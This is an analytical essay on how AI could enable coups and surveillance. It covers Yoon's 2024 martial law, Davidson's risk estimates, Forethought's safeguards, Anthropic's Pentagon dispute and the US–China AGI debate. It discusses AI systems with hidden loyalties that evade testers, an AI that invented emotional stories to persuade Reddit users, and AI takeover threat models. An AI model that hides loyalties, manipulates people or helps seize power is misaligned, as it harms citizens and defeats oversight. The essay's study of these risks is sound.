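South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, tested this check on 3 December 2024. He was fighting an opposition-controlled legislature over his budget and over investigations into his wife, and he declared martial law on television at 22:27. The decree banned political activity, including sessions of the National Assembly. People objected, stalled or resisted in roughly this order:

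1. **Spring 2024.** Yoon reportedly told his defence minister and his intelligence chief over dinner that he would declare martial law soon. Both objected. In September he gave the defence ministry to a man he had known since high school, who asked at his confirmation hearing, "Do you think the military would even follow the order?"
2. **Just before the declaration.** Yoon called 11 cabinet members to his office. Several later testified that he simply informed them of his decision.
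3. **Around 23:00.** An officer who controlled the airspace over Seoul held up the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because he didn't know the purpose of the flight. The deputy head of the intelligence service later testified that a general had asked him to help find people on an arrest list, and that he did not act on it. Yoon denied ordering the arrests.
4. **Around midnight.** Lawmakers got past soldiers and police into the Assembly while citizens and party staff obstructed the troops outside. A colonel later testified that he had received an order to drag lawmakers out, and that he told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge.
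5. **01:02.** All 190 lawmakers who had made it to the chamber voted to lift martial law.
6. **04:30.** Yoon and his cabinet lifted it.

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, at the second attempt. Investigators tried to arrest him on 3 January, but his security service stopped them. They arrested him on 15 January. In April the Constitutional Court removed him from office by eight votes to none. The court said the Assembly had been able to vote quickly against martial law partly because citizens resisted and partly because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

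Yoon's seven-year sentence, which became final in July, covered violating cabinet members' right to deliberate, falsifying the official proclamation and using his security service to resist arrest (Kim, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). He had also appealed against a life sentence for rebellion. But in November judges cleared him of lying about whether he had always planned to hold a cabinet meeting, because suspicion alone did not prove guilt (The Korea Times, *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case*, 2026).

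The cabinet was the weakest check on Yoon that night. He got around it by leaving out nine of its members and informing the rest. He had also filled several top military posts with men from his old high school. But he couldn't choose every colonel and airspace controller, and people in those jobs slowed him down.

### A thought experiment: the same night with obedient AI

This part is all speculation. Suppose AI systems that put the president's orders first had held every post in the armed forces, police and security services.

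There would have been no refusals lower down the ranks. The helicopters would have left on time, the intelligence service would have searched for the people on the list, and the reinforcements would have crossed the bridge. Lawmakers would still have headed for the Assembly, since Yoon couldn't have replaced them with software. But lifting martial law took 151 votes, a majority of all 300 members, so his forces could have blocked it by keeping out just 40 of the 190 who got in. Machines might not have shared the human soldiers' hesitation to hurt the people in their way.

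The courts would also have kept their human judges but had nobody to enforce their rulings. Yoon's human bodyguards gave way after 12 days, but robot guards might never have done so.

Much less automation could also have made a difference. Approving flights and locating phones are office tasks that don't require robots. The helicopter delay took up about a quarter of the 155 minutes between the declaration and the vote. If software had approved the flights at once, the special forces could have arrived while most lawmakers were still on their way.

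If the AI systems had instead put the law first, they might have stopped Yoon sooner than people did. South Korea's constitution lets the Assembly end martial law, so an order to keep lawmakers out was fairly clearly illegal. The declaration was harder to judge. Presidents can declare martial law, and the Constitutional Court took four months to rule that Yoon had misused that power. An AI system would have had minutes, and if every unit ran on the same model, a single mistake could have decided the outcome.

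### Sudden and gradual takeovers

Yoon attempted a sudden self-coup, which needs overwhelming force for a few hours or days. An elected leader can also remove checks one at a time, by packing the courts, changing election rules and harassing the press. Davidson's best example is Venezuela, which he describes as a healthy democracy in the mid-20th century and an authoritarian country by 2020. This slower route depends more on persuasion, legal skill and surveillance, and much less on soldiers.

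Present models are more useful for the gradual route:

| Ability | Mainly useful for | Do present models have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching records and messages for opponents | Gradual weakening | Largely; Chinese police already use language models for similar work |
| Persuading voters | Gradual weakening | Probably, though the evidence is thin |
| Finding legal loopholes and grounds for prosecution | Gradual weakening | Probably, if lawyers check the results |
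| Planning a long political struggle | Both | Unclear |
| Hacking military systems | Sudden self-coup | Partly; the best models can break into simulated company networks |
| Replacing soldiers | Sudden self-coup | No, although drones can do part of the job |

On persuasion, Davidson told AXRP about an experiment in which an AI posted on a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. The AI researched each person, invented emotional stories to suit them and, as he remembered it, did better than nearly all human posters. Filan pointed out that the experiment broke the forum's rules and would probably never be published. Changing someone's mind on a forum they joined for that purpose is also easier than winning an election, where the other side has AI too.

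Davidson expected AI to master political strategy later than coding or mathematics, because a developer can check a proof automatically but has to wait years to see whether a political plan worked. Models have become much better at long tasks since that interview, so this ability may come sooner than he expected. But they still have only a small and messy set of real power struggles to learn from.

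A government that wanted to misuse today's AI would therefore probably start with surveillance and selective prosecution. Opponents could have time to react, but there would be no single event, such as a coup attempt, to make them rush to the legislature.

### How likely and how bad

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a number he called "very made up". The estimate has no time limit and covers coups by AI companies as well as by presidents. He suggested that a coup might need two uncertain steps with a chance of about 40% each, which would give 16% rather than 10%, and then wondered whether the total should be higher because either a company or a president could stage a coup. Most of the uncertain steps he mentioned, such as hiding a secret loyalty from testers, apply to coups by companies, so the estimate is of little use for judging the risk from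 presidents in particular.

He was more definite about the harm, ranking AI-enabled coups second in importance to a takeover by AI itself and above terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. His main reason was that the effects of a coup could last. Many people want power, and someone who had seized it with AI could hold on to it, whereas nearly everyone has an interest in stopping a pandemic. He also thought extra effort would do more good on coups than on AI takeover, because so few people work on coups.

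Davidson also thinks an American coup would be bad for other countries. American companies now compete to sell AI abroad, which keeps prices down, and many powerful Americans want good relations with allies. A dictator could ignore the allies and order every company to charge extortionate prices.

He considers autocracies like China and Russia even more vulnerable, because their leaders have already removed most of the checks.

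Past self-coups provide a rough check on the American estimate. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, counted 147 worldwide between 1950 and 2022, or about two a year. His definition requires a self-coup to be rapid as well as illegal, so it excludes gradual takeovers. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* covers 1945 to 2024 but defines an "autocoup" as staying in office past the end of a mandated term. Yoon's martial law fits Goldsmith's definition but not this one, because his term had more than two years left.

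Neither count is a rate for established democracies. Cases in those countries are rare, and researchers can disagree about which countries qualify. Uruguay had been a democracy for decades when its president closed parliament in 1973, but Peru had returned to elected government only 12 years before its president did the same in 1992. Both presidents had the army's support. Ordinary coups also happen mostly in undemocratic countries. The political scientist Timoneda reports that nearly three-quarters of attempts since 1946 took place in dictatorships, and that about half of all attempts failed.

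Suppose that ten of Goldsmith's 147 cases happened in established democracies, and that there were 30 such countries on average. The ten and the 30 are invented for illustration. The chance of a self-coup would then be 10 ÷ (30 countries × 73 years), or about 0.5% per country per year and 1.8% per four-year term. With three cases instead of ten, it would be about 0.5% per term.

These rates come from a time when leaders needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. If Davidson is right that AI will remove that need, the rates are too low for the future. If he is wrong, the invented 5% chance per term used earlier for a president entrenching himself looks too high. However, Goldsmith's count doesn't include leaders who entrench themselves gradually.

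### Would other people's AI stop the president?

Filan raised the objection that courts, legislators, companies and journalists will have powerful AI too. Davidson replied that only the government decides which software runs on the government's machines. For example, a court's AI could write a ruling against the president but couldn't take control of his drones.

This answer works well for a sudden self-coup but less well for a gradual one, in which the opposition could use AI to find abuses in public records, prepare lawsuits and answer propaganda. Exclusive access to the best models would give a president an advantage in a gradual self-coup, but a small gap between Chinese and American models would limit that advantage, because an American opposition party can download a Chinese model that is only a few months behind the frontier. The small gap that worries Anthropic therefore gives Americans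 some protection against their own government, though it wouldn't protect them against robots loyal to the president.

Another objection is that soldiers must obey the law and not just the president. Davidson agrees that American soldiers are strongly committed to the Constitution and would be very unlikely to help with a coup. But that commitment may not carry over to machines. Today's military AI systems follow instructions and leave human operators to judge whether an order is legal. Davidson thinks a robot army that obeyed only the president would violate the spirit of the Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it, since its framers didn't have robots in mind. Filan adds that the Supreme Court tends to follow the text.

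Presidents also rarely control how the government deploys technology. Procurement officials, contractors and legislators all have a say, and Davidson expects a future army to use hundreds of different AI systems, which would be hard for any one person to control. He made this point about company executives, but it applies to presidents too. Forethought replies that a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, which provides a legitimate reason to demand obedient systems, and that governments could deploy such systems hastily in a crisis.

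The objection is strongest over short periods. Automating most of an army would probably take longer than one presidential term, so a president who planned to misuse an automated army would have to start the process and hope to still be in office when it finished. The greater danger may be a president who inherits one from a well-meaning predecessor.

### Safeguards

Forethought recommends rules for AI, technical measures to enforce them, and wider sharing of power over the technology. Its main proposals are:

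- Developers train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups, and write the same limits into government contracts.
- Independent auditors search models for secret loyalties, with access to the training data and the models' inner workings.
- No single person commands enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders pass through several officials, possibly with a judicial veto.
- Armies build their AI systems with models from several independent companies.
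- Legislators and oversight bodies get access to strong models too, so that the executive has no monopoly on them.

An ambitious president could try to abolish all this. Forethought answers that he can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on his own, and that companies and legislators would resist losing their own influence. It also expects many leaders to be opportunists, who would take power if it were easy but wouldn't work for years to make it easy. The point about opportunists is the most convincing. The argument about terms of service is weaker, because a government that dislikes one company's terms can buy from another.

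Filan worried that training AI to follow the law could make countries too stable, since the United States began with an illegal rebellion. Davidson accepted that even a careful version might do this. He suggested that in a constitutional crisis AI could follow its best prediction of what reasonable Supreme Court judges would decide. That might have worked in South Korea, where the judges were unanimous, but it would help much less when judges are closely divided.

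Using several suppliers is a more practical safeguard. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control a military robot while another company's AI could shut the robot down. Each company's models could also check the other's for secret loyalties. A cautious company that refuses to supply the government could therefore make a coup easier if its refusal leaves the army with a single supplier. But staying would help only if the army used the models to check one another, and a president who wanted obedient machines would have strong reasons to avoid such checks.

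## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and AI surveillance in the United States

Forethought wants developers to write limits into their government contracts. Anthropic had two such limits in its terms with the Pentagon, and in 2026 the Trump administration tried to make the company drop them. The resulting dispute is the best evidence so far of how much a supplier can restrain an elected government.

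### The demand, the refusal and the penalties

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War had a version called Claude Gov, whose looser terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With both limits in place, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

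In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous lethal weapons and domestic surveillance. Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended.

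On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. He made two threats that are hard to reconcile. One was to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, which no administration had ever applied to an American company. The other was to use the Defense Production Act to declare Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to provide it without limits.

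Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

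Federal agencies obeyed quickly. Trump's order was a social media post that cited no law, but within about a week the State Department, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others had cut off Claude or begun to. The civil service is one of the checks that a president planning a self-coup would have to overcome, and it put up little visible resistance here. (Giving up a chatbot is a much smaller matter than arresting lawmakers, so this is weak evidence about what the same officials would do in a coup.)

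Anthropic told the court that the penalties could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers asked the company what the penalties meant for them.

### The government's reasons

In his main argument, Hegseth wrote that "the Commander-in-Chief and the American people alone" would determine the fate of the armed forces, and he accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. At the February meeting, he had called Amodei's concerns "understandable" but said the department had plenty of other suppliers who never raised them.

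The department also made a security case in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael argued that an AI model is a black box, that Anthropic could change how it behaves, and that the company might disable it during a war.

Two incidents had added to his distrust. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders offered exceptions to their limits, but only if officials called the company in real time to ask. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked the executive's questions to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and before the penalties, Amodei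 told the department that he had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

The phone calls are the government's best example. If a swarm of drones attacked faster than humans could respond, a commander might need an autonomous defence and would have no time to call Anthropic. That is a good reason for the government to buy a different model, and Anthropic had offered to make the switch easy, but it is a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for its payroll.

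Michael also counted Anthropic's statements to the press as part of the risk, writing that the company had become "increasingly hostile". This reasoning badly hurt the government's case in court.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the measures before her on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's post. In the *Anthropic vs. DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she wrote that the department could simply have stopped using Claude, and that the measures seemed designed to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon's technology chief responded that the ban still stood, according to Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026). Lin had no jurisdiction over the second designation, and on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused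 to suspend it. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against judicial management of military AI during an active conflict.

Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence of such a danger. Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model once the department has it. By the time she ruled, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

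On 25 September the Washington court ruled for the government by two votes to one. The 2018 law in that case is broader and covers "any person" who might manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that the law doesn't require a bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic might have no remote off switch, but pointed out that the company trains every new version of Claude and that the department can't use old versions forever. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

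Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law and disagreed with her mainly about motive. Lin concluded that Anthropic's public criticism drove the penalties, while the majority concluded that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. They were judging partly different acts, since Lin was also ruling on the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

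On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk under the 2018 law. Lin's judgment had struck down the other designation, along with Trump's wider ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

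Congress played only a small part in these events. The narrower law requires the secretary to explain a designation to congressional committees. Hegseth wrote to the committees, but his letters didn't describe any milder measures he had considered.

### The Air Force order and the NSA

The government was also divided about whether it could do without Anthropic. In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from all software for weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk their Pentagon business. Within a month, it told them to disregard the instruction for now (*U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*, 2026).

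Meanwhile the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of War, had kept using Claude Mythos. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and fixing flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos. The agency was also testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks. One recently departed official said giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament".

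Neither court ruled between the Air Force's two letters. Mythos's usefulness may therefore have protected Anthropic more than the law did that summer, although nobody has published the Air Force's reasons. If so, that protection may not last, because Mythos Preview was only about four months ahead of its closest American competitor.

### Punishment or principle?

Critics think the administration punished a company for setting limits. Defenders think elected officials, not companies, should decide which lawful uses of AI the military needs. Much of the record fits both views. For example, everyone in the case, including Anthropic, agreed that the department was free to stop buying Claude.

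Three facts are very hard to explain without a wish to punish:

- Hegseth's order covered business that had nothing to do with the military. Taken literally, a company with a Claude chatbot for its customers could not have been a defence contractor. Government lawyers later told Lin that contractors would not lose their contracts for using Claude on unrelated work.
- Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties three days before Michael finished the memo that was supposed to justify them.
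- On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and said that "we are very close here".

The third is also evidence that officials didn't really expect sabotage. The NSA's use of Mythos is too, although different parts of a government can disagree, and an agency might accept some risk to get a tool it badly needs.

The timing of the demand supports the department's defenders. The department asked for "all lawful uses" in autumn 2025, before the dispute became public, and Hegseth's January order applied to every AI supplier, so he didn't invent the clause to punish Anthropic. This is consistent with a sincere belief that companies shouldn't set the military's rules, but not with the idea that the whole conflict was a pretext.

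Both sides are probably partly right. The Pentagon's demand reflected a principle that many reasonable people share, but that principle doesn't explain why a civilian agency like the National Endowment for the Arts had to stop using Claude.

The episode is weaker evidence about whether this administration would use AI against its opponents. Lin's account contains no evidence that the department planned mass surveillance of Americans. A government with bad intentions would want a contract without limits, but so would one that merely disliked taking instructions from a supplier. Suppose 95% of governments with bad intentions would demand such a contract, as would 70% of those that only disliked the instructions. Someone who had put the chance of bad intentions at 10% should then raise it to about 13%. The penalties are stronger evidence because they show that officials were willing to use national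 security powers against a critic.

The case also shows that the contract terms could do little by themselves. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on Claude Gov and could not directly see how the department used it. If Hegseth had signed the contract and ignored it, Anthropic might never have found out. A supplier that wants its limits to hold also needs safeguards such as inspections or a model that refuses prohibited requests.

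Finally, a promise to stick to lawful uses protects Americans only as well as the law does. Three kinds of surveillance show how much the law currently allows.

### Immigration enforcement

In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, software that combines government records to help officials choose whom to deport and track who has left the country. ICE agents also use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that photographs a person's face and searches for it in government databases. According to the Department of Homeland Security's privacy paperwork, people could not decline a scan, and the government could keep the pictures for 15 years, even those of citizens.

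ICE relies on its general powers to question and arrest people over their immigration status, and no federal law deals specifically with facial recognition by police. Several Democratic senators asked ICE in 2025 to stop using the app, but the agency continued to use it.

Licence plate cameras affect many more people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes the network run by the American company Flock Safety, whose cameras log passing cars in more than 6,000 cities. Businesses and homeowners' associations own much of the data. Some states restrict what police may do with such records, but informal sharing has let federal agencies get around those restrictions. Police officers must give a reason for each search, but they often write something so vague that an audit can't catch abuse, and Flock can't detect it either.

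In August 2025 Illinois's secretary of state announced that Flock had let Customs and Border Protection search data from Illinois cameras, against state law. The announcement led Flock to pause its pilot programmes with federal immigration agencies.

### Visa holders' speech

In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for signs of support for Hamas or other banned groups. The department called the programme "Catch and Revoke". Since June 2025 it has also told student visa applicants to make their accounts public.

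The secretary of state can revoke a visa at his discretion, and immigration law lets the government deport a person whose presence he thinks would seriously harm foreign policy. In August 2025 the State Department said it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas that year. It attributed about 4,000 of these to crimes such as assault and drunk driving, and 200 to 300 to support for terrorism. It revoked the visa of Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student who had co-written an article in her university newspaper criticising the university's response to the war in Gaza. Immigration agents arrested her in March 2025, and a judge ordered her release in May.

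In September 2025 William Young, a federal judge in Boston, ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech. The remedy he ordered in January 2026 protected members of the academic associations that had sued, not all visa holders, and it didn't stop the government from reading visa holders' posts.

It is unclear how much AI contributed. An official testified at the trial that analysts had looked into more than 5,000 people, most of them named on Canary Mission, an anonymous website that lists critics of Israel, and had written 100 to 200 reports, covering at most 4% of the names. A website and a team of analysts were enough to do this damage, but they could cover only a tiny share of the country's more than one million foreign students. A language model could read everyone's posts and draft a report on each person. It would still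 make mistakes, but those might not deter a government that mainly wanted to frighten people.

### Buying what a warrant would otherwise require

Phone apps collect their users' locations, and data brokers sell that data. In September 2025 ICE bought access to Webloc, a tool that can show which phones were in a chosen area and where they went afterwards. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get someone's location history from a phone company. Federal agencies maintain that the ruling doesn't apply to data anyone can buy, a position that could affect almost everyone with a smartphone.

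In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that ICE and two other agencies had broken privacy rules when they bought location data. ICE said in early 2024 that it had stopped using such data, but less than two years later it bought Webloc. Congress has not yet passed a proposed ban on these purchases.

Anthropic's limit on surveillance probably matters most for the analysis of personal data. A record of one phone's movements is a long list of coordinates, and somebody has to work out that its owner visits a clinic on Tuesdays and a union office on Thursdays. Frontier models could do that for millions of people and combine the results with their posts, purchases and browsing. Anthropic's refusal might delay this kind of analysis, at least until another supplier agrees to help. It has little effect on ImmigrationOS, Mobile Fortify and Flock's cameras, which don't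 need Claude.

### Does the type of government matter?

In a study published in June 2026, Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems, four from countries that standard ratings class as democracies and two from autocracies.

| System | Country | Rating | What it does | Status in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Liberal democracy | Logs licence plates | Expanding |
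| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Electoral democracy | Looks for suspects in crowds | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Liberal democracy | Flags possible welfare fraud | Dismantled |
| Lavender | Israel (used in Gaza) | Electoral democracy | Recommends military targets | Reportedly no longer in use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Closed autocracy | Flags people in Xinjiang for investigation | Expanding |
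| Sfera | Russia | Electoral autocracy | Recognises faces in the Moscow metro | Expanding |

For each system, they traced ten stages, from the original idea through procurement, testing and rollout to oversight. Most of their sources were official documents, audits, news investigations and human rights reports, which they read mainly in July and August 2025. They then looked for features that help a government do any of six things, such as escape accountability or repress people before they act.

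They had expected these features to differ a lot between democracies and autocracies, but they found versions of them in both. For example, human review was often a formality. Israeli analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets, mainly to check that the person was male, although the system was wrong about 10% of the time. American police typed vague reasons into Flock's search box. Russia introduced Sfera as a convenient way to pay for the metro, and by 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people over protests.

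The study also found that a system can be dangerous without being centralised. Flock's network belongs to so many customers that it is hard to say who is responsible for it, and even harder to shut it down. The systems also did not depend on very capable models, which agrees with the evidence from Xinjiang.

This is good evidence against assuming that surveillance is safe because voters chose the government, but it doesn't show that democracies and autocracies are equally dangerous. Sania and colleagues deliberately left out scale and impact, and they put off studying features that might prevent harm, such as courts that can order a government to stop. They also picked systems that already looked worrying and had enough documentation in English, so their study can show that a problem exists in democracies but not how common it is.

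The two cases differ enormously in scale. Xinjiang's authorities held up to a million people in camps, while the State Department, by its own count, revoked no more than 300 visas for alleged support for terrorism. Öztürk was released after about six weeks on a judge's order.

The one system that officials formally dismantled was also in a democracy. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck, found that it was more likely to wrongly flag people who weren't Dutch citizens, and dropped it after a series of bias audits. But this is weak evidence that democracies dismantle more of their systems than autocracies do. Even if autocracies dismantled a quarter of theirs, as the four democracies formally did here, there would be a 56% chance (0.75 × 0.75) that neither of the two autocratic systems had been dismantled.

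The democracies' record also looks worse for people who can't vote. Gazans can't vote in Israeli elections, and immigrants without citizenship and foreign students can't vote in American presidential elections. An elected government loses little support by watching these groups, so they depend almost entirely on the courts for protection. American courts freed Öztürk and protected the members of a few academic associations, but they left the monitoring in place.

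## The debate over Chinese or American control of powerful AI

Most of the world's people can't vote in American elections, so an American lead in AI would leave them depending on a government they didn't choose, just as a Chinese lead would. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025), a citizen of neither country, asked readers of the forum LessWrong why he should prefer one to the other. (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party and USG is the United States government.) He was pessimistic about the outcome of developing powerful AI, but he accepted for the sake of argument that it would serve the national interest of a great power, and asked what life would be like for a non-citizen under each government.

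His question is about severity, so it assumes that one government controls AI strong enough to overrule everyone else. Others on LessWrong have since discussed it, and some ended with only a weak preference for the United States. One writer considered eight possible futures and found a clear reason to want an American win mainly in the one where governments stay much as they are now, which seemed the least likely. Another was ambivalent, partly because the Chinese Communist Party's fear of rivals might make it quicker to stop an AI that was slipping out of control.

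### How the two governments compare

People who call one outcome worse often have different harms in mind. Separating them gives a mixed picture, though mostly in America's favour.

| Question | Better record | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of citizens | United States, clearly | A ruler who can't lose power might behave differently |
| Treatment of foreigners | United States, probably | It varies a lot by country and by president |
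| Use of force abroad | China, in recent decades | China has never had overwhelming superiority |
| Chance that the regime reforms | United States | China changed a great deal after Mao |
| Chance that power passes to another leader | United States | Elections must still decide who governs |
| Room for dissent while control is being established | United States, clearly | That period could be very short |

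The repression in Xinjiang makes the answer on the treatment of citizens clear today. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, an essay by an Australian on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests it might not stay clear. A Chinese government that nobody could overthrow would have less to fear from protests and hostile speech. Tiny drones could stop anyone who turned violent, so the state would have less need to police opinions in advance. The essay also gives good reasons to doubt this. Authoritarian governments have rarely loosened control even when secure, and the freedom to criticise a government isn't worth much if nobody can change it.

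Some people expect China to share the wealth from AI more fairly than the United States would, because it keeps its billionaires in check. A commenter made this case in the discussion of Tomás B.'s question. Jackson Wagner replied that Xi Jinping opposes what Xi calls "welfarism" and would rather invest in industry and military strength than help people buy things. Wagner also thought American policy could change quickly if AI upended ordinary people's incomes.

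China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, while the United States has since fought in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere. But this may only show that China lacked the means. One reply to Tomás B. said the United States mostly left other countries alone even when it had extreme military dominance. The closest historical case is 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons and it didn't try to rule the world with them. That is some evidence of restraint, although it had few bombs at first and its president faced an election in 1948.

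China's government has reformed before. After Mao died in 1976, his successors abandoned much of his economic programme while keeping one-party rule. Taiwan, which shares much of China's cultural heritage, became a democracy. One commenter cited a 2011 study by Christian Welzel, who used surveys from 87 countries to compare support for values such as personal autonomy and free expression. The difference between Asia and the West disappeared once he accounted for education and access to knowledge. So the main obstacle to reform in China is probably the party rather than the culture.

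The United States' biggest advantage is its openness to dissent. Erich Grunewald, another commenter, argued that the world would be more likely to hear about reckless decisions or alarming AI behaviour in America than in China, because China censors its media and suppressed information about the origins of COVID. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company refusing the military's terms, suing the government in two courts and winning in one of them, as Anthropic did.

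### The argument from checks

The best argument for preferring American control goes roughly like this:

1. Turning powerful AI into unchallengeable power takes time and needs many people to cooperate.
2. During that time, American courts, legislators, voters and journalists can stop or replace a leader who goes too far.
3. China's equivalents are much weaker.
4. So powerful AI is less likely to end in tyranny if it starts out under American control.

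*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) gives good support for the second premise. Voters can correct mistakes without understanding AI policy, because they only need to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out. This ability becomes more valuable as the future becomes harder to predict. Voting rights are also hard to take back, since that requires either broad consent or a coup.

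Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison between AI-funded governments and oil states. Oil states own the oil and need only a few people to extract it and sell it abroad. If citizens and private companies owned the AI, the government would still depend on them for revenue. Even if one company owned all of it, voters could elect politicians who promised to take the profits and share them out. This works only while votes decide who governs and the government doesn't own the AI.

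Goldstein and Salib also discuss the danger of values or rulers becoming permanently fixed. The usual argument for this danger assumes a single "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power. They say that no such institution has ever existed and that elections and separated powers are there to prevent one. If they are right, an American government is unlikely to get the kind of power that Tomás B. asked about. But we would still not know much about how the government would behave if it got such power anyway, perhaps through an AI-enabled coup.

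The third premise also has critics. Mitchell Porter, a commenter who thinks American society is friendlier to the individual, argued that China is not "some arbitrary tyranny", because the party contains factions and in principle the masses can force it to change course when a leader becomes oppressive. But these checks can be very slow. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's drive to industrialise and collectivise farming, led to a famine that killed tens of millions before the party fully reversed the policy.

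### The argument from unchecked power

The best reply says that the type of government stops mattering once its leader has this much power:

1. AI that can overpower every foreign army can also overpower any opposition at home.
2. Whoever commands it can therefore ignore the courts, the legislature and the voters.
3. A country whose leader can ignore them is no longer a democracy, whatever its constitution says.
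4. So the outcome depends more on that leader's character than on the political system the country started with.

A commenter called sanyer made this argument to Tomás B., and its first premise is close to Katzke and Futerman's warning.

The second premise assumes that one person or a small group commands the AI. Another commenter, mako yass, found this implausible for an AI company. Its leaders would need researchers who would do something evil, illegal and personally dangerous, and who trusted each other not to blow the whistle. Sanyer replied that AI systems could do the researchers' work. The premise therefore becomes more plausible as AI replaces the people who might object, in a government as well as in a company.

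The third premise blurs the difference between a leader who can ignore the courts and one who does. One commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* thought earlier American administrations with overwhelming power might have kept behaving democratically out of inertia, but expected the current one to exploit such power eagerly. A country that stays free because of its leader's habits has lost its checks on power, but its citizens are still much better off than under a tyrant.

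A reply to *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI) could achieve any political result by manipulating public opinion, without breaking a law. Elections would still take place but would no longer restrain anyone.

If the leader's character matters most, it helps to know what makes one ruler better than another. In Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Tom Davidson said that rule by ten people would be bad but much better than rule by one. Ten people would bring more moral views and have to compromise, and a psychopath would be less likely to make every decision. He also wanted rulers to be competent and willing to let people with different ideas flourish. Excellent AI might not make a ruler competent, because he could choose AI advisers that only agreed with him.

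None of these qualities belongs to one nationality, but a country's political system affects who ends up in charge. An American president who became a dictator would probably have had to break the constitution and crush people who resisted, so he might well be worse than the average president. A Chinese leader would only have to keep his job, though he would have got it by rising through a party that jails its critics.

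### How speed and entrenchment change the answer

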